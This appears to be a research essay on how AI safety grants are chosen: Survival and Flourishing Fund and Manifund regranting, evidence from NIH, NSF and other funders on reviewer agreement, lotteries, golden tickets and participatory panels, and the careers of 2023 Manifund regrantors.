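The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements list its recommendations but not what the grantees later did. The best-known estimate of its results is Stein-Perlman's guess, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, that its grants probably achieve over half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. If the true figure were 60%, and value rose in proportion to spending, a better system could have done as much good with about $38 million as the 2026 main round did with $63 million.

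This is one participant's judgment, and he didn't base it on follow-up with grantees. Part of the gap comes from his disagreements with other recommenders and the funders about which projects are good. He still called the decisions "moderately good".

One commenter on his post also judged the grants separately from the process. The commenter had long been a fan of the Fund for "the outputs it produces" but agreed that it was slow and awkward for applicants. They gave no examples of grants that had gone well.

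Manifund's list of successes is some indirect evidence in the Fund's favour, because the Fund's recommenders noticed some of the same promising groups despite a much slower process. The Fund supported Apollo before the regrantors did, Timaeus a few months after them, and Neuronpedia later on.

Manifund's method would give the Fund more credit for Timaeus than it gives the regrantors. Multiplying the Fund's $455,000 by 53 gives about $24 million, which is more than the $21.29 million that the Fund's announcement listed for the whole second half of 2023. Few people would accept this as proof that the value of the Timaeus grant alone covered the cost of that whole round, and the same caution should apply to the regrantors' smaller stake in Timaeus.

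## What do volunteer panels and participatory grantmaking elsewhere show?

Government science agencies have used part-time judges for decades, and researchers have studied those judges' decisions on a scale no AI safety fund could match. Some charities let the people affected by their work choose the grants, but there is much less evidence on how well this works.

### How volunteers review science grants

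Staff at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, invite working scientists to join review groups that each cover one field. The scientists keep their university jobs, and NIH has traditionally paid them only a small honorarium. *The Quiet Attack On Science*, 27 UNIHTED's critical account of recent changes at the agency, lists the loss of incentives for reviewers as one of those changes.

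Reed (2025), in *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review*, reports that NIH cancelled over 370 review meetings in about six weeks because of a government shutdown in late 2025. These meetings would have brought together more than 11,000 reviewers to judge more than 24,000 applications, or about 30 reviewers and 65 applications per meeting. Each application needs at least three written critiques, so the average reviewer had six or seven to write. By comparison, a Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender has to form at least 50 opinions.

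NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) describes the agency's usual review procedure. The assigned reviewers score an application's likely impact from 1 to 9, where 1 is best. The review group normally discusses only the half of applications with the best preliminary scores. Every member then scores each of those applications, even those they weren't assigned, and NIH averages the scores. Salaried NIH staff use the scores and the agency's priorities to propose which applications to fund, and senior officials decide.

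NIH staff have gained more freedom to depart from reviewers' scores. Many of the agency's institutes used to set a cutoff score, called a "payline", and fund nearly every application that scored better. For decisions from January 2026, NIH (2025) told them to weigh the reviews alongside health priorities, the scientific workforce and the available money. In August 2026 the agency proposed going further by showing applicants and officials only which of three broad categories an application fell into (*Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes*, NIH 2026).

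NIH would still calculate the exact scores but hide them even from the staff who choose the grants. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that hiding the scores would make it harder to tell when officials had overruled the scientists. That is a serious drawback, though the scores may be less precise than they look.

NIH money has also become scarcer. DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous blogger who reviews for NIH, puts the success rate for grant applications at about 13% in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20%, in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*. DrugMonkey suspects that staff discretion already decided many of the 2026 grants, because so many applications with excellent scores were not funded.

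Applications to NIH have reached record numbers. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) limits discussion at most meetings to the top 30 to 35% of applications. Those in the middle third can still be funded without discussion.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields of American science, has cut back its reviewing too. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reports that most proposals now need two reviewers instead of three, and sometimes only one of them has to come from outside the agency. Panel meetings became optional in December 2025, according to COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*. An NSF staff memo attributes the cutbacks to the backlog from the shutdown and a much smaller workforce.

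NSF also struggles to find reviewers in small or fast-moving fields, and FASEB's *Washington Update* says the agency will start by revising its conflict-of-interest rules. AI safety is both, so its funders have even more trouble finding reviewers.

### How much do reviewers agree?

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement among reviewers about which applications were better. Even reviewers who noticed the same flaws could give quite different scores, because they differed in how they converted strengths and weaknesses into a number. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed.

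But all 25 applications had eventually won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that this makes agreement look much worse than it is. Judges who can easily tell a good singer from a bad one may still disagree about the finalists. Erosheva and her colleagues looked at 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities, and 72 to another funder, and estimated reliability at above 0.6. (Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. It is 0 if the scores are pure noise and 1 if reviewers always agree.)

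Reviewers can usually recognise a weak application, but a fund with little money has to choose among strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, an analysis of another set of biomedical reviews, found that pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the best. The narrow range of quality probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three proposals from a set of 48 submitted to the NIH, and agreement was still low even though half of the set had failed to win funding.

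*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, covering 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. It estimates the reliability of a single review at roughly 0.2 to 0.3. At 0.25, averaging three reviews gives a reliability of 0.5, and averaging nine gives 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

Nine reviews per proposal would take a part-time panel a lot of time. With 200 proposals and 12 recommenders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund would need 1,800 reviews, or 150 from each recommender. At 35 minutes per review, each recommender would spend almost 90 hours.

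Choosing different reviewers might not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues had expected hand-picked specialists to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed about 15% more. Very little of the disagreement came from some reviewers consistently differing from their colleagues. Most of it depended on the particular application or had no identifiable cause.

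Discussion can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, compared four mock panels that reviewed some of the same applications. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance, discussion raised agreement within panels from 0.08 to 0.67, but agreement between panels afterwards was −0.05. Each panel had settled on a view that other panels did not share. If Lightcone Commons evaluators come to agree through discussion, a funder may therefore have only weak evidence that they are right.

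### Do the scores predict good research?

Reviewers can disagree a lot and still be useful on average. In its survey of research on peer review, the blog Nintil supports the system with by far the largest study, which covers 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants in the same field and year whose applicants had similar records, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents.

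The scores were especially good at predicting great successes. The same ten-point difference was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. This is evidence against the common complaint that panels punish ambitious ideas, but the study covered only funded grants, and the boldest proposals may have been rejected. Citations are also an imperfect measure, since the scientists who cite a paper tend to share the reviewers' tastes.

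In the same study, about 1% of the grants had scores so poor that staff must have made an exception to fund them. Among these, the grants with the worst scores tended to earn more citations, so staff seem to have chosen their exceptions well. But they made exceptions rarely and after reading the panel's criticisms, whereas regrantors routinely act alone, often without a written objection to consider.

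The economist Danielle Li found in 2017 that NIH reviewers were better at judging work related to their own, but also favoured it. The benefit of their knowledge seemed to slightly outweigh the harm from their bias, so a rule excluding everyone with a connection to the work could make decisions worse.

In an experiment at a research university, 142 evaluators scored 15 proposals each and showed the opposite bias, giving lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. They also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Perhaps experts notice more flaws in work they know well. The evaluators also didn't know who had written the proposals, whereas NIH reviewers do, so some of the favouritism at NIH may be toward people more than ideas. AI safety grantmakers nearly always know the applicant's name and often know the applicant personally, so they are probably closer to the NIH case.

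### Applicants who review each other

In distributed peer review, each applicant must review some of the competing proposals. Astronomers developed the method to allocate telescope time, and the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, has been trying it for humanities projects since 2024.

For one Volkswagen Foundation call, 323 applicants on 140 proposals each scored and commented on four or five other proposals. The foundation ranked the proposals by their average score, leaving out extreme scores. A normal panel judged the same proposals separately, and the foundation made awards based on both reviews, according to its *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)*. The two methods chose some of the same proposals, but each also chose some that the other didn't, according to Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (2025). Given how much ordinary panels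 disagree, this difference doesn't mean that the applicants judged badly.

Each proposal got nine to eleven reviews, about as many as the Norwegian figures suggest are needed for good reliability. The duty to review didn't seem to deter people from applying. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* notes that the foundation received more proposals than in previous years.

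UKRI, Britain's public research funder, cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65% when it piloted the method, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. It now plans to use the method more widely for calls that attract many applications. For an AI technology call in August 2026, UKRI (2026) also let other members of an applicant's team do the reviewing, so project leaders didn't have to do it all.

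The grantmaking.ai round came close to this when it rewarded applicants for good comments on each other's proposals. It had 581 applications, so requiring each applicant to review five others would have produced about 2,900 reviews without paid evaluators. But many applicants for small AI safety grants are newcomers, who may not recognise when an idea is old or dangerous. Some would be reviewing a direct rival's proposal, and few would want to discuss a health problem or a dispute with an employer in front of strangers. The method would suit small research and training grants better than anything sensitive.

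### Lotteries among good proposals

If reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals, a funder could save time by drawing lots. The British Academy has done this since 2022 for humanities and social science grants of up to £10,000. Reviewers check which applications are good enough, and a lottery picks the winners from those. The Academy announced 212 awards from 1,200 applications in 2025.

The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports more applications from and awards to researchers of Asian background, and a wider range of universities. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028. The increase may have come partly from people who had not applied under the old system because they assumed they would lose. It does not show whether the research got better or worse.

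Other funders hold the lottery first and review only the proposals they draw. *Lottery before peer review* (2025) estimates that this cost 68% less than conventional review, counting everyone's time. Compared with an earlier procedure, submissions from women rose by 10% and the number of funded projects led by women rose by 23%. About half of the applicants preferred the lottery-first system.

For AI safety, it matters a lot whether a lottery comes before or after review. If grantmaking.ai had drawn 150 of its 581 applications at random and read only those, an outstanding project would have had a 74% chance of going unread. That is a serious risk for a funder who hopes that one grant in a hundred will matter more than all the others. A lottery only among projects close to the funding threshold would carry much less risk, because reviewers could first fund the obvious successes and reject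 anything that looked harmful.

It would also be a more reliable way to measure what grants achieve than comparing applicants just above and below a threshold, because chance, not the managers, would decide who got the money.

### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets a reviewer fund one proposal regardless of what the rest of the panel thinks. In *Wildcard in the review panel*, Feliciani (2026) says that each reviewer usually gets one ticket per call, and that the tickets are meant to help risky, unusual or interdisciplinary work that would be rejected if reviewers' scores were averaged.

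According to Science|Business, NSF's programme officers can already fund a proposal that ranked a little lower but stood out, and NSF has planned a pilot of a ticket that would let reviewers do the same. NSF's Erwin Gianchandani gave the example of a reviewer who is "really enamoured with a particular proposal" when the other panel members aren't.

This is the closest thing in public science funding to regranting, but it is more cautious. Ticket holders choose from proposals submitted to an open call and can hear their colleagues' objections before they decide. They also get only one ticket, so if they use it on a mediocre project, they can't use it on a better one. Regrantors can make dozens of grants, and no one is required to challenge their choices first.

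No funder appears to have published results on whether golden-ticket projects do better than others. The best available test is indirect. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* examined whether disagreement is a sign of hidden potential, using 227 biomedical projects funded from 2,063 applications. Projects that split their reviewers did not earn more citations, although projects with better average scores did.

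This is mildly discouraging for regranting, but all 227 projects in the study had won funding on their average score. The study therefore couldn't include projects that one reviewer loved and the others disliked enough to reject, which are the ones a golden ticket would save. A trial could follow the ticket winners alongside proposals that the panel had ranked just above and below the normal cutoff.

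### When the people affected choose the grants

Participatory grantmaking involves the people a fund is meant to help in its grant decisions. A fund for disabled people, for example, might have a panel of disabled people. Some panels make the final decision, while others advise the foundation's staff.

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, piloted a review panel of local people in San Mateo County, California. Its community team looked for panellists with relevant experience of life in the county, a commitment to fairness and enough free time. The team trained the panellists, who then reviewed applications and helped guide the decisions. The training and reviewing took each person about 40 hours over two months. According to CZI, the pilot led to $13 million in grants for 139 organisations, an average of about $94,000 each.

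The panel members' time was probably a small part of the cost. If there were 20 members and CZI had paid each of them $60 an hour for 40 hours, the total would have been $48,000, less than 0.4% of the grants. Staff also had to recruit, train and support the panel, and CZI's account doesn't include a figure for that work. Forty hours is slightly more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund asks of its recommenders, but CZI's estimate includes training, which many of the Fund's recommenders seem to have needed.

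CZI's account is typical in not comparing the panel's choices with those its staff would have made. One Project (2025), which campaigns for participatory funding, says that communities in control of money achieve "measurably better outcomes". Other reviews are more careful. Porticus' *Understanding the effectiveness of participatory approaches in philanthropy* accepts that participation has benefits but finds large gaps in knowledge of its long-term effects. The Centre for Evidence and Implementation's *Participatory grantmaking* (2023) says philanthropy in general is short of good research.

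Part of the reason is that participatory funds can't afford formal evaluations, according to a practitioner writing in Candid's *Whose Impact Are We Measuring?*. The practitioner argues that the large foundations asking for evidence should pay for it, and also asks who gets to define impact. If a panel values a youth club because it gives people somewhere to go, a study of exam results may miss that benefit. This is a fair objection to some studies, but accepting it makes it harder to tell when a panel has chosen badly.

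The main argument for participatory grantmaking is fairness, since many people think they have a right to a say in decisions about their own lives. People who know a neighbourhood may also spot a good local group that a foundation would overlook. There is no good evidence that the method is faster, and training a new panel probably makes the first round slower.

### Which findings apply to small AI safety grants?

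The research on reviewer disagreement applies most directly to AI safety grantmaking. AI safety has fewer settled standards than medicine, and its grantmakers often spend less time on each application than NIH reviewers do, so their scores near the funding threshold are unlikely to be more reliable than NIH scores. If two $10,000 projects both look good, a fund would do better to decide quickly or toss a coin than to spend weeks choosing. It can then save extra reviews for large or risky grants.

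Li's finding about expertise probably applies to AI safety too, and it supports using working researchers despite their biases. But NIH has so many scientists to choose from that it can ask those with close personal ties to an applicant to stay out of a decision. In a field where many qualified judges have lived or worked with the applicants, the same rule might leave nobody who understands the project. Disclosure and a second reader from another part of the field are more realistic safeguards.

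The link between NIH review scores and later success is harder to apply to AI safety. NIH applicants usually submit detailed plans and early results, and many run established laboratories. Many small AI safety grants go to beginners, so reviewers have less evidence to judge and citations are a poorer measure of the result.

Science panels also spend little time considering whether a project could make the world worse. AI safety funders using lotteries or golden tickets would need a separate check for harm, with someone able to reject a project.

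The research on panels also leaves out what regrantors may do best, which is to fund people who never applied, as Joel Becker did with Rob Long. Panels judge only the applications they receive, so studies of how well they rank proposals can't show how many good projects never reach them.

The agencies' division of labour would be easier to copy. NIH's volunteers read applications, write critiques and vote, while permanent staff recruit them, chase deadlines, deal with applicants and manage the grants. At the Long-Term Future Fund, people with other jobs did much of the administrative work themselves, and applicants waited when those jobs got busy. NIH's backlog shows that permanent staff don't guarantee quick decisions, but a volunteer with only six critiques to write is less likely to cause delays.

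Participatory grantmaking is the hardest to transfer, because it isn't clear who should be on the panel. Advanced AI could affect nearly everyone, including people not yet born. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Fairness Track looks for recommenders who can represent people with little power, but it relies on experts to speak for those people instead of asking them directly. The method would fit better where a grant has a definite group of users. For instance, recent trainees could help judge training programmes, since they know which ones taught them something and which mainly improved their CVs.

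## Does part-time grantmaking lead to full-time grantmaking jobs?

A few part-time grantmakers have moved into salaried grantmaking, but many more have stayed in research or continued running organisations. Manifund argues that regranting benefits regrantors as well as the projects they fund, because giving someone a small budget can reveal their talent and help train them. Its example is Joel Becker, who became a regrantor in 2023 and joined METR's technical staff in 2025, though METR hired him to do research.

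### Why a small budget might lead to a job

The most obvious benefit of part-time grantmaking is practice, which is hard to get elsewhere. When EA Funds needed new fund chairs in 2023, it said people had few chances to gain hands-on grantmaking experience. It also had too few experienced grantmakers to manage new ones.

When it launched, Manifund wanted people without grantmaking experience to gain some "in a small-stakes context". Rachel Weinberg, who was building Manifund's website, got a $50,000 budget mainly so that she could test the site as a user. She wrote that nobody would have hired her as a grantmaker in another context.

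Regrantors may learn slowly from practice alone, since they can wait years to find out whether a grant worked. Supervision might help them learn faster. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) names three guest managers, Daniel Eth, Evan Hubinger and Ozzie Gooen, who worked "under close supervision" for one round. Hubinger later joined the regular committee.

A part-time role can also produce a record that employers can check. Manifund's 2023 *OpenPhil Grant Application* gives this as one argument for publishing every grant and the reasons for it. Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund have less to show, because the Fund doesn't publish their individual choices. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons fall between the two, since the funders who read their assessments may be looking for staff.

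Finally, a small budget could serve as a job trial. One commenter on Manifund's launch suggested letting candidates for grantmaking jobs give away about $10,000. Most of the money would still do good, so if a beginner's grants did 80% as much good as an experienced grantmaker's, the trial would effectively cost $2,000. However, Austin Chen pointed out that $10,000 pays for only a month or two of someone's salary, or roughly one grant. An employer could see how the candidate investigated that grant, but would learn little about their judgment. Becker's first $51,000 covered eight grants, and a trial of that size would cost about $10,000 on the same assumption.

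### People who moved into grantmaking

The clearest cases of part-time grantmakers moving into full-time grantmaking jobs are two fund chairs who joined Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal joined the Long-Term Future Fund's committee in June 2020, became the fund's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy's staff that April. Max Daniel joined the committee of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports the effective altruism movement, in March 2021. He became its chair in mid-2021 and joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Both stayed on as volunteer chairs until 2023.

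Practice may have helped them get the jobs, but contacts probably did too. Claire Zabel, their supervisor at Open Philanthropy, also advised EA Funds, so she could easily have heard about a promising fund manager before any interview. This route may be harder to take now, because when the two organisations separated in 2023, EA Funds said it was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy.

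Lowe Lundin became head of the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. Before that, he led Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors who support projects that help other charities, and ran the AI grantmaking program at the Astralis Foundation. A reasonable guess is that he led Meta Charity Funders first, because EA Funds seems to list his jobs from newest to oldest. But EA Funds gives no dates for these jobs, and Lundin's own summary lists some of his jobs in a different order. It is also unclear whether leading Meta Charity Funders was a part-time job. He had other relevant experience from co-founding a training organisation, Impact Academy, and working on AI in venture capital.

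Marcus Abramovitch became a Manifund regrantor in 2023 and has led his own fund there, the Falcon Fund, since April 2026, but the role is unpaid. The fund makes grants for animal welfare, particularly for work on how advanced AI will affect animals. *Manifund's Falcon Fund* (Abramovitch and Austin Chen, 2026) cites his early support for the founders of Apollo Research and Timaeus as a reason to trust him with the money. It also cites about $1.5 million of his own donations, mostly to animal welfare, so regranting was only part of his record.

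The Falcon Fund hoped to raise $2 million by mid-May and had given away $140,000 in five grants by late September. Abramovitch takes no salary from the fund and works as a statistician at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human labour. He is still a part-time grantmaker, but he has more authority than before.

Linchuan Zhang went from volunteering for the Long-Term Future Fund in early 2022 to working almost full-time for EA Funds by September 2023. By 2026 Zhang was a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, according to Manifund's list of people it would like as regrantors. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's report on 2022 and early 2023, is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project.

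The same list includes people who took other routes. Oscar Delaney went from strategy research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy to policy grantmaking at Macroscopic, and Manifund mentions no part-time grantmaking in between, so a part-time role isn't a necessary first step. Some people also leave full-time grantmaking, as Matt Putz did when he moved from Coefficient Giving to METR.

When the Long-Term Future Fund ended, EA Funds hired Lundin, rather than one of the departing managers, to head the fund's replacement. According to Manifund, several of those managers planned to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. They had plenty of practice and a long public record, but the people with the strongest records may be the least likely to want the job.

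### What happened to Manifund's 2023 regrantors?

A few careers can't show how common such moves are, so the table sorts all 16 regrantors counted in Manifund's review of 2023 by their main work in 2026. Five had budgets of up to about $400,000, and the other eleven had about $50,000 each. A few of the work descriptions come from profiles that may be out of date.

| Main work in 2026 | Regrantors | Number |
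|---|---|---|
| Runs or helps run a research, training or policy organisation | Adam Gleave, Dan Hendrycks, Ryan Kidd, Renan Araujo, Rachel Weinberg | 5 |
| Works at an AI company | Evan Hubinger, Tristan Hume, Joel Becker, Marcus Abramovitch | 4 |
| Researches or studies | Nuño Sempere, Isaak Freeman | 2 |
| Invests | Leopold Aschenbrenner | 1 |
| Runs a funding platform | Austin Chen | 1 |
| Unclear | Ted Suzman, Gavriel Kleinwaks and the pseudonymous "Qualy the Lightbulb", who withdrew within weeks | 3 |

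(Manifund launched with 14 regrantors and later approved at least four more, so a couple of others may have dropped out before the count.)

None of the 13 people whose work is known had moved into a salaried job choosing grants. Chen comes closest, but he was already running Manifund when he gave himself a regrantor's budget. Six of the 13, including Chen, still worked at the same organisation as in 2023. Even if the three people whose work is unclear had all become program officers, they would make up only 19% of the full group of 16.

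The role led more often to further part-time grantmaking. According to Manifund's dashboard, Becker, Kidd, Abramovitch and Chen were active in the 2025 cycle, and Sempere and Freeman gave only $100 each. Ten of the 16 are on Manifund's 2026 list of people it would like to give budgets to. Some had also made grants before 2023. Gleave, for example, was a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund from 2020 to 2022, before he became a regrantor.

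This group is a hard test of the idea that regranting trains future program officers, because Hendrycks and Gleave already ran organisations and Hubinger had a research job at Anthropic that few people would leave for grantmaking. Manifund found that most of the regrantors with large budgets were too busy to look for many grants. A program of recent graduates might have a very different result. The group is also small. If 10% of regrantors normally became full-time grantmakers, a group of 13 would still include none about a quarter of the time.

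Even a higher count would not have shown that regranting caused the moves. Manifund looks for people with good judgment and wide contacts, and foundations presumably want the same qualities, so its regrantors would be attractive candidates even if they had never had a regranting budget. People who already hope for a career in grantmaking also have more reason to apply. Becker's move to METR raises the same problem. His Manifund profile describes a background in economics and AI research, which could easily explain why a research organisation wanted him. He has since moved to Anthropic.

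Manifund's waiting list could provide a better comparison. In the first week after the launch, 15 people applied to be regrantors. Manifund accepted two and shortlisted four more, and it was still trying to raise money for the candidates on its waiting list. Both the accepted and the waitlisted candidates had impressed Manifund, so a difference in their later careers would be better evidence of the effect of having a budget. But Manifund probably funded its favourites first, and both groups are tiny. The FTX Future Fund assigned budgets partly at random, which could have allowed a better comparison, but it kept the names private, so outsiders can't follow those careers.

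### What employers ask for

In August 2026, EA Funds advertised for an associate program officer to work full-time with Lundin and spend more than 80% of their time on grantmaking. It cared most about agency, which it described as taking initiative without being asked, and about knowing the AI field well enough to have independent views on it. It did not include grantmaking experience, part-time or otherwise, among these priorities.

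Regrantors with small budgets get practice at finding and assessing projects, but they usually do little of the fundraising and program planning that more senior jobs involve. Astralis Foundation's *AI Governance Fund Lead*, an undated job notice, describes someone who would handle grants of $50,000 to more than $2 million, from finding opportunities to evaluating results. The fund lead would also set strategy and look after relationships with grantees. Success would mean tripling the amount raised and given away in the next year.

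The number of openings also limits how many part-timers can make the move. Coefficient Giving has 43 people on its AI-focused grantmaking teams, about as many as hold Speculation Grant budgets at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Coefficient Giving had no open roles in mid-October 2026, and Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis were not advertising any by the start of November. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was advertising for two program officers in its AI resilience program. The Centre for Effective Altruism was looking for someone to head the EA Infrastructure Fund. These openings change quickly, but there are clearly far fewer of them than part-time grantmakers.

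### What a part-time grantmaker can show

A regrantor applying for one of these jobs can offer some good evidence of agency. For instance, Becker and Araujo set up a scholarship for people who came from China or had lived there. They invited nine people to apply for $2,400 to $4,800 each to research AI safety or governance. This impressed Manifund, which had hoped its regrantors would create opportunities as well as respond to applications.

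Written explanations can show knowledge of the field, especially if they include doubts and say what would change the writer's mind. Examples of rejected projects would also help, since program officers spend much of their time rejecting applicants. Fund managers and recommenders whose assessments are private could ask a colleague or funder to describe their work.

Employers should still be wary of a list of successes. According to the Falcon Fund's launch post, Abramovitch "nudged" a friend to start Mechanize and offered the first investment. A reader objected that helping a company with Mechanize's aims should not count in favour of someone's AI safety record. Abramovitch replied that the friend was already starting the company, that it had no trouble raising money, and that he himself would have left the story out. Chen, who had wanted to include it, took responsibility for any mistakes.

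A complete list of grants is much more useful. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* lists all eight of Becker's 2023 grants with their amounts, including the one that was still unclaimed. An employer could pick two or three at random, ask Becker why he made them, and call the grantees.
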